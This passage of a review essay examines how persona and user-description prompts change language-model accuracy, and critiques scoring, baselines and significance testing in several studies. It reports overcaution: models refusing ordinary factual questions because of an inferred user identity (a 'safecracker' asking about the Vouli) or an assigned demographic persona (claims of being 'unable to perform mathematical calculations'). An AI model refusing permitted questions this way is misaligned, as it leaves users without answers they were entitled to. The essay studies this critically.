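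That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single miss in 48 attempts counts against a question. The model imagined earlier, which knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest, scores about 70% every time, but its question instability would be 19% over two settings and 40% over 48. Outcome instability is also hard to interpret, because it multiplies change in rank by the spread of scores. A value of 4.5 could mean that personas move three places when their scores are 1.5 points apart, or nine places when their scores are half a point apart, in which case the movement would hardly matter.

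The way a question was presented caused more instability than temperature did, and the best and worst personas for a task changed from one setting to another. The language of the prompt also mattered in the Qwen3 experiments described earlier. If a study using one format finds that a lawyer is the best persona for law questions, a different persona might well do best in another reasonable format.

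### Describing the user

Accuracy can also fall when the prompt describes the user instead of assigning the model a persona. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short first-person description of the user before each factual question. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking about a pioneer of that field. Others came at random from a large collection of personas, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking the same question. The right answer doesn't depend on who asks, and the researchers used a system message to instruct the model to be an objective question-answering assistant.

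An unrelated user significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models only on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

| Model | No description (%) | Related user (%) | Unrelated user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
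| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, lost 22 points, or 55% of its baseline accuracy. The newer Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 lost 3 to 4 points. But on GPQA, an unrelated user had no significant effect on any model.

The 18% is below the 33% that a model would average by guessing randomly among three answers, which suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet often gave no answer. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases, across all datasets, where an unrelated description changed whether the answer was right. The model claimed not to know in 868 of them, remarked on the mismatch between user and question in 565, and declined in 206 because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. These labels overlap, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned them with guidance from one of the researchers, so the counts are approximate. In one example, a user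 described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model refused to help with burglary, although it had answered "Greece" without the description.

In 35 cases, the model mistook the user's identity for its own. For example, it told an orthodontist that it couldn't name a river because its knowledge was focused on dentistry. Such confusion was rare. In most of the failures, the model could answer the question but didn't because of something it inferred about the user. If a persona study counts every missing answer as wrong, a similar refusal will look like a loss of reasoning ability. Demographic personas also cause abstentions, as the next section describes.

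More pointed descriptions of the user could still lower a stronger model's accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the prompt described the user as credulous and to 16.0% when it described the user as sceptical.

The gains from related users need more cautious interpretation, because the model being tested wrote the user descriptions after seeing the question. For a question about where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one of the more detailed descriptions mentions research at German universities, which hints at the answer.

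### A 44-point gain on AQuA

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested expert roles on 20 models from before the current generation, none trained as a reasoning model. In the prompt, they told each model that it was an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. The two baselines were the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step". In the headline result, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, rose on AQuA from 23.2% with the step-by-step phrase to 67.3% with a role, a gain of 112 correct answers out of 254.

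Gemma 3's baseline score on AQuA looks suspiciously low. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, and the same model gets about 86% on GSM8K. The greater difficulty of algebra over grade-school arithmetic doesn't obviously explain the low score, since Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model, scores 54.7% on AQuA with the plain question. Missing steps don't obviously explain it either, since the phrase that asks for them raised Gemma 3's accuracy by only 2 points.

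The scoring script may be the cause. According to Khan and colleagues, it selects the first token in the reply that fits the answer format, which for AQuA is a capital letter from A to E. They also say it looks for a cue such as "The answer is" and scans the reply in reverse if there isn't one, so the exact order of the steps is unclear. The script can't usually be taking the first number in GSM8K replies, because that number would often come from the working and the scores would be low. They are high, so it presumably finds a cue in those replies. If it found no cue in an AQuA reply and took the first matching letter, it would count a reply that began "A train leaves" as A, whatever the reply concluded.

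How many replies would the script have to misread? Let f be the share that it reads correctly, and suppose the model's real accuracy is 67% without a role too. If misread replies score 20%, like guesses, then

0.67f + 0.20(1 − f) = 0.232,

which gives f = 0.07. The script would have to misread 93% of the baseline replies, or about 65% if every misread reply counts as wrong. Scattered errors wouldn't be enough, but a habit such as ending most replies in a form that the script doesn't recognize could do it.

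Several other results fit this explanation. As a mathematics educator, the model scored 58.7% with the role after the question and 23.2% with the role split around it. A change of placement seems unlikely to reduce the model's algebra ability that much. The 67.3% came from the role of software developer, so it isn't evidence that mathematical expertise helped. On a set of high-school reading questions with four options, Gemma 3 scored 23.7% with the plain question and 84.0% as an educator, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 72.6% with no role.

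The best comparison is with MATH, a set of competition problems for which the researchers told models how to format the answer. On MATH, Gemma 3 gained 11 points over its better baseline in intermediate algebra but lost 7 in number theory and 6 in prealgebra. Its scores in the other four subjects changed by less than 2 points, and the average change across all seven was about zero.

One example suggests that a role can improve the answer itself. On the only AQuA question the paper prints with Gemma 3's final answers, the model chose a wrong option under both baselines and the right one with a role. But one example can't account for 112 questions. MATH is also a different test, without lettered options, so a role could help on AQuA but not on MATH. Format probably explains most of the gap, but this is an inference. Khan and colleagues don't report how many replies the script failed to read,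 and they acknowledge that they did no detailed error analysis. Rescoring the original replies by hand would show how much of the gap comes from format.

Unreadable answers probably affect other results in the study too. Gemma 2 9B, prompted to act as a poet, got only 10 of the 254 AQuA questions right, while guessing would get about 51. Bad reasoning alone would rarely produce a score that low. With the poet persona, GPT-4o mini fell from 78.7% to 20.1% on AQuA, but only from 80.6% to 77.8% on TriviaQA, where the answer is a word or name rather than a letter.

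### The same study without its headline

The typical effect is much smaller. For each model, the table compares the best result with a predefined role to the better of the two baselines. OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that also require common sense.

| Test | Models that gained | Median change (points) | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 of 20 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +4.1 |
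| AQuA | 15 of 20 | +2.2 | −5.5 | +44.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 5 of 20 | −4.9 | −51.8 | +12.0 |

The largest change was a drop in Gemma 2 9B's score on OpenBookQA, from 88.6% with the plain question to 36.8% with a role. The step-by-step phrase alone lowered the score to 47.6%, so most of the drop doesn't depend on the persona, and it may be another scoring problem.

Selecting the best-scoring prompt could explain much of the typical gain on AQuA. For most models, the role's score is the best of six combinations of role and placement, picked using the same questions the score is measured on. If all the prompts were equally good and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of six would still beat the better of two baselines by about 1.7 points on average, close to the median gain of 2.2. The standard deviation is a rough estimate based on the answer changes in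 Kim and colleagues' AQuA experiment.

Khan and colleagues also tested six models after changing the word "expert" in the prompts that had worked best. These are the mean changes in accuracy. The paper calls them relative changes, but many of them match whole numbers of AQuA questions only if they are percentage points.

| Change of wording | AQuA | OpenBookQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" removed | −1.3 | −4.5 | −2.0 |
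| "Top" instead of "expert" | −1.4 | −5.3 | −1.1 |
| "Amateur" instead of "expert" | −3.6 | −7.8 | −2.2 |

"Amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that explicit cues of expertise matter. But "top", which means much the same as "expert", also lowered the averages. The original prompts were chosen as the best of several candidates, so almost any rewording would tend to do worse. The difference between "top" and "amateur", 1 to 2.5 points, is a fairer estimate of the effect of stated skill.

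### Controls for a sound study

To attribute a change in accuracy to a persona, a study needs at least these controls:

- Several paraphrases of both the persona and the baseline, to show how much scores vary with wording alone. If the researchers want to report the best wording, they should choose it on one set of questions and measure it on another.
- A neutral persona of equal length, to account for the effect of adding any text. Since even a favourite colour can change accuracy, one such persona is too few, and it is better to average over a dozen.
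- Equal reasoning length. Both prompts should ask for written steps, with the same token allowance, and the study should report how many tokens the model used. Comparing only replies that happen to be equally long doesn't work, because harder questions tend to produce longer replies.
- Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unreadable replies. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% under a persona that abstains on 20% of the questions. Among the questions it answers, it is right 56% of the time, so most of the fall may come from abstaining. The persona may abstain on the harder questions, however, so the baseline needs scoring on the same answered questions.
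- Paired significance tests, such as McNemar's test, which Akpinar and colleagues used. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the earlier example, with 40 changes in one direction and 10 in the other, it is 18. A study that tests many personas also needs a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level about 2 of 41 personas with no effect would seem to have one.

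## Experiments with demographic personas

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got over a third fewer answers right when it was assigned a religious or physically disabled persona. About half of the errors under those two personas were refusals to answer. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and later studies of demographic personas usually start from it. Newer models have mostly shown smaller effects, but the follow-up studies leave out important parts of the original design.

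### Nineteen identities on 24 tests

Gupta and colleagues chose 19 personas from five groups: disability, religion, race, gender and US politics. The disability personas are a physically disabled person and an able-bodied person, and the religion personas are a Jewish person, a Christian, an atheist and a "religious" person. Personas from the other groups include an Asian person, a transgender woman and a lifelong Republican. Under each persona, the model answered 4,199 questions from 24 datasets, made up of 22 MMLU subjects, a BIG-Bench Hard task about sports, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. The researchers told the model to show its work on everything except the programming problems.

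The researchers put the persona in the system message, using one of three wordings. The first stated the persona and added, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The second required answers in strict accordance with the nature of the identity, and the third instructed the model to stay true to the role's characteristics and attributes. The researchers chose these from ten candidates after checking that the model could maintain a detailed identity under each one. To check this, they assigned a persona with a stated age, religion, hair colour and other traits, then asked the model about each detail.

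The researchers ran each wording three times on the study's main model, the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, because the answers varied a little even at temperature zero. A persona's score on a dataset for that model is therefore an average of nine runs. They ran 12 of the personas once each, using the second wording, on a November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, on GPT-4-Turbo and on Llama 2 70B Chat.

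Most comparisons use a "Human" persona, given in the same three wordings, as the baseline. The model's accuracy with this persona did not differ significantly from its accuracy with no persona, so the instruction to adopt an identity didn't lower scores by itself. The researchers added an "Average Human" persona to show how the model plays a character of ordinary ability.

### How far accuracy fell

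The physically disabled and religious personas had average relative drops in accuracy of at least 35% from the Human baseline. The physically disabled persona scored below even the Average Human. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop, and the African persona had a significant drop on only 4 of the 24 datasets.

Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas within the same group. For each of five such pairs, the table lists the dataset on which the second persona fell furthest behind the first.

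| First persona | Second persona | Dataset | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | Physically disabled | High-school world history | 62.5 |
| Atheist | Religious | College physics | 56.4 |
| Obama supporter | Trump supporter | Python programming | 48.6 |
| Jewish | Christian | College mathematics | 26.4 |
| Lifelong Democrat | Lifelong Republican | Professional law | 16.7 |

The largest drop from the Human baseline was 69%, for the religious persona on college chemistry. Unless the baseline was above 81%, which is unlikely for gpt-3.5, this persona scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Wrong answers alone can hardly explain such a low score, so the model probably often failed to answer.

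The paper reports bias in 80% of personas for gpt-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two figures use different criteria. For gpt-3.5, a persona counts if its accuracy fell significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. A persona with no effect would meet this criterion 46% of the time if each comparison had a 2.5% chance of a false drop. For GPT-4-Turbo, a persona counts if its overall accuracy differed significantly from the baseline, as it did for 5 of 12 personas, on one wording and one run. The sizes of the accuracy differences make a better comparison. GPT-4-Turbo had a much smaller disability gap, and its drops between paired personas reached about 20% on the worst datasets, compared with more than 60% for gpt-3.5.

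The November version of gpt-3.5 had larger accuracy drops than the earlier June version. Llama 2 had a smaller gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas, but significant gender differences on 13 datasets.

When Gupta and colleagues combined identities, a physically disabled religious persona scored higher than either the physically disabled or the religious persona alone, though it should have scored lowest if stereotypes simply added up. They suggest that the second identity offsets the first on questions where only the first lowers accuracy. By contrast, when they combined a badly affected identity with a mildly affected one, as in "physically disabled man", accuracy was between the two.

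### Refusals and silent mistakes

In many replies, the model explicitly declined to answer. When assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, it wrote that it was "unable to perform mathematical calculations". As a religious person, it wrote that it had no expertise in physics, and as a Trump supporter, that it knew little about transition metals. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it doesn't. Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the abstentions came from the model's original training, its later safety training or a fixed filter.

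Abstentions made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist. The share was below 11% for the race, gender and politics personas.

An illustration with invented scores shows how much this could explain. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right at baseline and 39 under the physically disabled persona. If 58% of the 61 errors are abstentions, the model declined about 35 questions and attempted 65. It got 39 of those 65 right, which is 60%, the same as its baseline. In general, if A is the overall accuracy and s is the share of errors that are abstentions, accuracy on the attempted questions is

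A / (1 − s(1 − A)).

If abstentions make up 49% of the religious persona's errors and its overall score is also 39%, its accuracy on the questions it answered would be 56%, so abstention would account for most of that drop too.

The persona's 39 right answers on the 65 questions it attempted can't be compared directly with the baseline's 60%, which covers all 100 questions. If the 35 declined questions were hard and the baseline got only 15 of them right, it got 45 of the other 65 right (69%), six more than the persona. If the declined questions were easy and the baseline got 25 of them right, it got only 35 of the other 65 right, four fewer than the persona. Abstentions that cite a lack of mathematical or scientific knowledge suggest that the model declined the harder questions, but the disabled persona's largest drop was in history.

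To exclude the effect of declined questions, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had attempted. They used one wording and one run for each persona because the set of declined questions changes from run to run. The gap between the able-bodied and physically disabled personas narrowed, as expected from the abstention figures, but large gaps remained on some datasets. They conclude that the model also reasons worse under some personas even when it attempts the question.

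The paper's example is weaker evidence than it appears. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona's accuracy was 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona's, but the dataset has only 99 questions. If the Obama supporter persona got 36 of them right, the Trump supporter persona got 22, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors if the two sets of answers were independent. Testing five pairs of personas on 24 datasets gives 120 comparisons, and a few would differ by that much by chance.

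The Trump supporter persona's 49% drop on MBPP, a programming dataset, is better evidence because it comes from 257 problems and nine runs, and abstentions make up only a small share of the errors for political personas. Those abstentions could still be concentrated in programming problems, and the paper doesn't break them down by dataset. Silent mistakes probably contributed to the drop, but how much is uncertain.

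### Prompts that failed to correct it

The researchers then tried to remove the gaps by adding a sentence to the prompt or changing the persona. They tested two pairs on four MMLU subjects each, using the wording about characteristics and attributes. The figures below are simple averages of the relative drops across each pair's four subjects.

| Change to the prompt | Able-bodied vs physically disabled (%) | Atheist vs religious (%) |
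|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 53 |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48 | 51 |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35 | 40 |
| Treat this role as equal in competence to any human | 25 | 59 |
| Make every effort, within the scope of the role | 39 | 83 |
| Add "who is an expert in the subject" | 50 | 20 |
| Add a profession, such as "physically disabled historian" | 6 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues say that general instructions had minimal or no effect, but the effects might be better described as unpredictable. Telling the model to treat the role as equal to any human nearly halved the accuracy gap for the disabled persona but widened it for the religious one. Asking it to make every effort within the scope of the role made the religious persona far less accurate, perhaps because the model took "scope" as a limit on what a religious person may know.

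If abstention was the main cause of the gap and the model followed the instruction not to refuse, much of the gap should have closed, but it barely changed. Either the model kept refusing or it replaced refusals with wrong answers, and the published averages don't show which.

Only giving the persona a matching profession worked reliably. A physically disabled historian persona did almost as well on history as an able-bodied one, so mentioning a disability did not by itself keep the model from answering. However, this comparison does not show how either persona did against the baseline. The researchers point out that this method is of limited practical use because a user has to know in advance what expertise a conversation will need.

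### Does the instruction invite stereotypes?

All three wordings assign more than a name or a manner of speaking. If a prompt tells a model to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of a religious person, the model may infer that religious people have distinctive abilities and use a stereotype to decide what those are. If this objection is right, the low scores reflect compliance with a leading instruction, and a plainer prompt might not produce them.

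Gupta and colleagues reply that none of the 19 identities justifies a lower score on any of the datasets. This holds even if the model was only portraying people realistically. Most people, religious or not, can't answer college chemistry questions, so a realistic portrayal would have lowered the Human persona's score too. The Human persona received the same instructions, and its score didn't drop. The gap between the Human and religious personas therefore came from the model rather than the wording of the instructions.

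The objection applies more strongly to the size of the drops. Under the most damaging of the three wordings, the physically disabled persona's average drop rose from 40% to 53%, and the gap between the two political supporters on programming rose from 49% to 72%. A study that used only that wording would have found much larger effects.

A bare instruction can produce differences too. Luz de Araujo and Roth assigned 162 personas using only "You are a" and a description. Averaged over three question sets, the best and worst personas differed by 20.8 percentage points in a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and by 4.6 points in GPT-4. The worst persona in GPT-3.5 was a person with a fascist ideology, though, and two of the question sets concern popular misconceptions and social stereotypes, so a fascist might be expected to do badly on them. Refusal rates also differed sharply between personas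 that described the same group in different words, which a stereotype about the group can't easily explain.

Wording also matters when the persona describes the user rather than the model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models about the user's age, gender or race in six ways, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations. Direct statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues, and the researchers caution against claims of bias that rest on a single cue. Guerra-Solano and Li found that the ranking of personas also changes with question format, so a gap under one prompt does not necessarily reflect a specific prejudice.

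### Results on newer models

Later studies found the large accuracy drops reported in 2023 in one small model and in a card game, but not in the larger models they tested on mathematics and knowledge questions. None of these studies tested the disability and religion personas on a leading model from 2025 or 2026 using exam questions with written reasoning, so whether such a model would still refuse or make more mistakes remains untested.

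The closest replication is *DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025), which tested 21 demographic personas on 1,000 grade-school problems from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Each prompt described a helpful American assistant, with one identity inserted, and asked for responses that "closely embody your identity". The baseline prompt was the same without the inserted word. The eight models are all small or mid-sized open models, mostly from 2024. The table gives the number of correct answers.

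| Model | Baseline | Physically disabled | Lowest-scoring persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 | 165 (physically disabled) |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 362 | 358 | 352 (Hindu) |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 218 | 207 (Pacific Islander) |
| Llama 3 8B | 350 | 355 | 336 (female) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 366 | 351 (straight) |
| Gemma | 472 | 469 | 463 (Asian) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 601 | 590 (Pacific Islander) |
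| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 597 | 584 (gay) |

Llama 3.2 3B's correct answers fell by 45% to 165 under the physically disabled persona, a drop as large as those in the original study. But guessing would be expected to give 250 correct answers, which is close to the model's baseline and well above 165. Its next-lowest scores were 210 for the Asian persona and 214 for the Jewish persona, contrary to common stereotypes about mathematics. These results look more like a small model failing to give usable answers than like prejudice about mathematical ability.

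Yin and Huang tested personas with random strings in place of identities, a control that Gupta and colleagues lacked. In four of the eight models, real identities changed accuracy significantly more than random strings did. But their measure counts gains as well as losses. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, 17 of the 21 personas scored above the baseline.

Disability personas barely changed the 70B models' scores, and no religious persona lowered either model's score by more than seven answers. This is the best evidence that the effect shrinks in larger models, but it has an important gap because these models probably answered without writing their steps. A 70B model that works through grade-school problems should get far more than 60% of them right. The original experiment required written work, which gives a model room to write that its character can't do mathematics.

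In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested personas that varied by sex, ethnicity and migrant status on 1,800 MMLU questions from 18 subjects. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B answer with only a letter. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were significant, and two remained so after a correction for multiple tests. Each comparison used 100 questions, so it could detect only fairly large differences, but a drop of 30 points would still have been obvious.

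That null result is weak evidence about the identities with the largest accuracy drops in 2023, because the study included neither disability nor religion. Race and gender had already shown modest effects on gpt-3.5, and Zheng and colleagues also found that the gender of a role had very little influence on accuracy. Equal exam scores also don't guarantee equal treatment. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked the same four models what salary a user should request, changing the user's identity made a significant difference in 111 of 400 comparisons.

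Among studies of newer models, *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) reports the largest drops. It tested personas on agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. The five tasks were a card game, simulated housework, online shopping, computer commands and database queries. Before each task, a short staged exchange told the model that it was, for example, a Black person, and the model agreed to help. Most scores on shopping and database queries moved by less than 3 points, but scores on the card game moved much more.

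| Persona | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Seventeen of the 18 persona scores were below the baseline. Cao and colleagues attribute this to latent stereotypes, but the personas that scored worst differed between models. The White persona scored best in DeepSeek-V3 and worst in Qwen3-235B. The effect of religion was just as inconsistent. A Christian persona lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 71.2 to 48.5 but slightly raised GPT-4o mini's.

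The baseline runs left out the whole staged exchange, and Cao and colleagues did not test a neutral persona, so the extra text alone could have lowered the scores. They also report no significance tests. On the housework task, every score for the race and origin personas is an even number, which suggests there were only 50 trials. If so, a 4-point change is a difference of two trials.

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, another 2025 model, on labelling hate speech, using personas that combined race, age and gender. The best-performing personas scored within about a point of the model's baseline. This comparison leaves out the worst-performing personas, where a drop would appear. Labelling hate speech also depends more on judgement than on the kind of reasoning that Gupta and colleagues tested.

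## Experiments with children, students and other low-ability personas

Experiments with low-ability personas, such as toddlers and struggling students, test whether a model can perform poorly when its character would be expected to. In the experiments described so far, these personas lowered accuracy only modestly. Newer models mostly keep answering correctly when the prompt says only that they are a child or a weak student, although their replies may sound very different. Accuracy falls sharply mainly when the prompt also tells the model to make mistakes, or when researchers remove information it needs.

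### Age in a gambling game

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, play a two-armed bandit game as people of different ages. The player has ten pulls to win as much as possible from two slot machines with different average payouts. Pulling the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and trying the other one to learn more about it is called exploration. Without exploring, a player may get stuck on the worse machine, but exploring too much wastes pulls.

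In each game, the researchers drew the two average payouts at random and added a little noise to the payout from each pull. They showed Vicuna its previous choices and payouts, told it to answer as if it were, for example, a 4-year-old, and let it reply only "1" or "2".

The 2- and 4-year-old characters won less than the 13- and 20-year-olds. Winnings rose with age up to 20 and then showed no significant change up to 60. To see how the strategy changed, Salewski and colleagues modelled the chance of choosing machine 1 as

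Φ(β₁V + β₂U).

V is how much better machine 1 looks on the evidence so far, U is how much more uncertain its payout is than the other machine's, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A larger β₁ means more exploitation and a larger β₂ means more exploration. As the persona's age increased from 2 to 20, β₁ rose and β₂ fell, so younger personas explored more, just as real children explore more than adults.

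Here, a low-ability persona changed performance without any instruction to fail. But the researchers compared the personas of different ages only with each other, not with a plain prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the young characters did worse than Vicuna normally would or the older ones did better.

Age had a much larger effect on writing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe 196 types of car in 45 words each, removed the names, and had an image-recognition model match photographs to the descriptions. With descriptions by a 2-year-old character, it identified about 4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 54.9% for a 20-year-old. Toddlers have few words for telling similar cars apart, so imitating their speech is enough to lower this score, though a model can do the same on a multiple-choice test and still choose the right answer.

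Salewski and colleagues also tested Vicuna on MMLU with three kinds of expert persona. For high-school computer science, for example, they used an expert in that subject, experts in other science and technology subjects, and experts from unrelated fields such as law. In all four of MMLU's subject groups, accuracy was highest with the expert in the tested subject and lowest with experts from unrelated fields, so an expert in the wrong field acted like a mild low-ability persona. But in the larger study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the expert's field made very little difference. The Vicuna experiment also used an unusual baseline, the average of four personas ("student", "average student", "person" and "average person"), some of which may have lowered accuracy themselves.

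### Playing children aged one to six

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, tested a skill that real children acquire at a known age. In one of their two tasks, a parent tells a child about Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a drawer, and the child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know his mother moved the chocolate. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children answer correctly by about four and a half. In the other task, the child finds pencils in a candy box and has to say what a twin sister, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains.

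GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the child's side of these conversations. The researchers set up the character in one of three ways:

- They stated the child's age.
- They had the model explain how children come to understand other minds, then continue a conversation with a child of a given age.
- They gave the model about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of the right age, without mentioning the age.

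Both models gave more right answers and used more complex language as the child character got older. But GPT-4 was often too accurate for the youngest characters. In the Maxi task, it gave a high proportion of right answers even when playing a one-year-old. Its characters were more childlike when child development was explained first.

One of the one-year-old characters answered, "Cup-cup! Choco!" The speech suits the age, but the location is correct, and a one-year-old shouldn't be able to work it out. In another reply, a two-year-old character said "Cupboard!" and the model added a note explaining that a child of two would get this wrong. The reply was apparently supposed to show a mistake, but the model mixed up the right and wrong answers. A right answer from a low-ability persona can therefore come from a failed attempt to portray a mistake, as well as from the model's own knowledge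 leaking into the reply.

The study ran 1,296 trials, but only 12 for each combination of age, task and model when the prompt stated the age, so its accuracy figures are imprecise. They also leave out irrelevant replies such as "in the kitchen". Both tasks are textbook examples, so the models had probably seen them in training, along with the right answers.

### Students told to make mistakes

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven models much more explicit instructions. They described a middle-school student who scores below average in mathematics and has four difficulties: careless errors in arithmetic and reading, lack of confidence, trouble with mental arithmetic, and anxiety. They told the models to "make realistic mistakes that align with these difficulties" and to label each sign of weakness with a comment. A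 matching persona described a high-performing student who makes no mistakes.

The researchers used 100 questions from GSM8K and averaged the results of three runs. They also tried self-refinement, in which the model checks whether its reply fits the student's level and revises it.

| Model | No persona (%) | Low-performing student (%) | After self-refinement (%) | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
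| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 49.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.7 |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle to play a weak student, and report that most lost less than 5% accuracy without self-refinement. But in their own figures, four of the seven models lost 12 to 29 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could solve almost every problem, got nearly three-quarters of them wrong after revising its answers to fit the character.

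The contrast score in the last column measures how differently a model writes as the two students. GPT-4o compared the weak and strong students' replies to each question and rated the difference in reasoning and manner from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). Its ratings correlated well with human judges' ratings (r = 0.77). o1 distinguished the two students more clearly than GPT-4o did, with a score of 2.7, but it answered 99% of the questions correctly as either student.

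o1's weak student often made an error and then corrected it. More than a third of its comments marked a miscalculation, a misread question or a similar slip. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training models to check for mistakes leads them to correct errors they have just made on purpose. The prompt may also have contributed, because one of its sample comments marks the words "I think it should be 5, no 6" as second-guessing, and nothing in the instructions requires the final answer to be wrong. Hesitating, slipping and recovering is a reasonable way to portray a student with low confidence, so o1's 99% isn't necessarily a failure to follow the prompt.

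Showing the models a sample reply by a weak student, with a wrong final answer, had inconsistent effects. Claude's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 93.3%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 79.3% to 68.6%.

The researchers then added a race to the persona, along with a description of the student's background. In most models, adding race weakened the effect of the low-ability description. Averaged over African American, white and Hispanic students, the low-performing persona's accuracy rose from 46% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74% to 89% for Claude. Measured after self-refinement, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 89%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 70%.

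The added text may affect accuracy more than the persona's race does. Claude's scores for the three groups were within 2 points of each other, and the accuracy gap between the weak and strong students shrank when the researchers moved the persona after the question. Senthil Kumar and colleagues see possible racial bias in differences between the groups, such as GPT-4o's 85.3% for white students and 81.3% for Hispanic students, but that gap is only 4 percentage points.

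### A role without instructions to fail

Before writing the long prompt, Senthil Kumar and colleagues tried a single sentence telling the model that it was simulating a student with above- or below-average mathematics performance. They report in a footnote that the two versions gave identical outputs. This was only a preliminary check, but a much larger study is consistent with it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to answer as a weak, average or strong student, deliberately giving little description of each. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American college admission test. The results below are for four of the models, without a persona and as a weak student.

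| Model | Medical (%) | English reading (%) | SAT reading (%) | SAT maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.8 → 86.2 | 63.2 → 62.8 | 66.0 → 66.7 | 72.7 → 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1 → 89.7 | 64.6 → 63.3 | 68.5 → 68.3 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 93.3 → 91.9 | 96.4 → 95.9 | 91.4 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 → 93.9 | 95.8 → 95.7 | 97.6 → 97.8 | 92.4 → 91.4 |

Across all 21 models and four tests, playing a weak student lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. Scores fell in 47 of the 84 comparisons and rose in 35. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for Llama 2 13B on the medical questions.

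Li and colleagues attribute this to a curse of knowledge, in which highly capable models can't "unsee" answers they know. That doesn't fit the weaker models in their data. GPT-3.5 could have scored much lower on three of the tests, but its average score as a weak student was half a point higher than without a persona. A simpler explanation is that a test question has a right answer, and a short description of the student doesn't specify any other answer.

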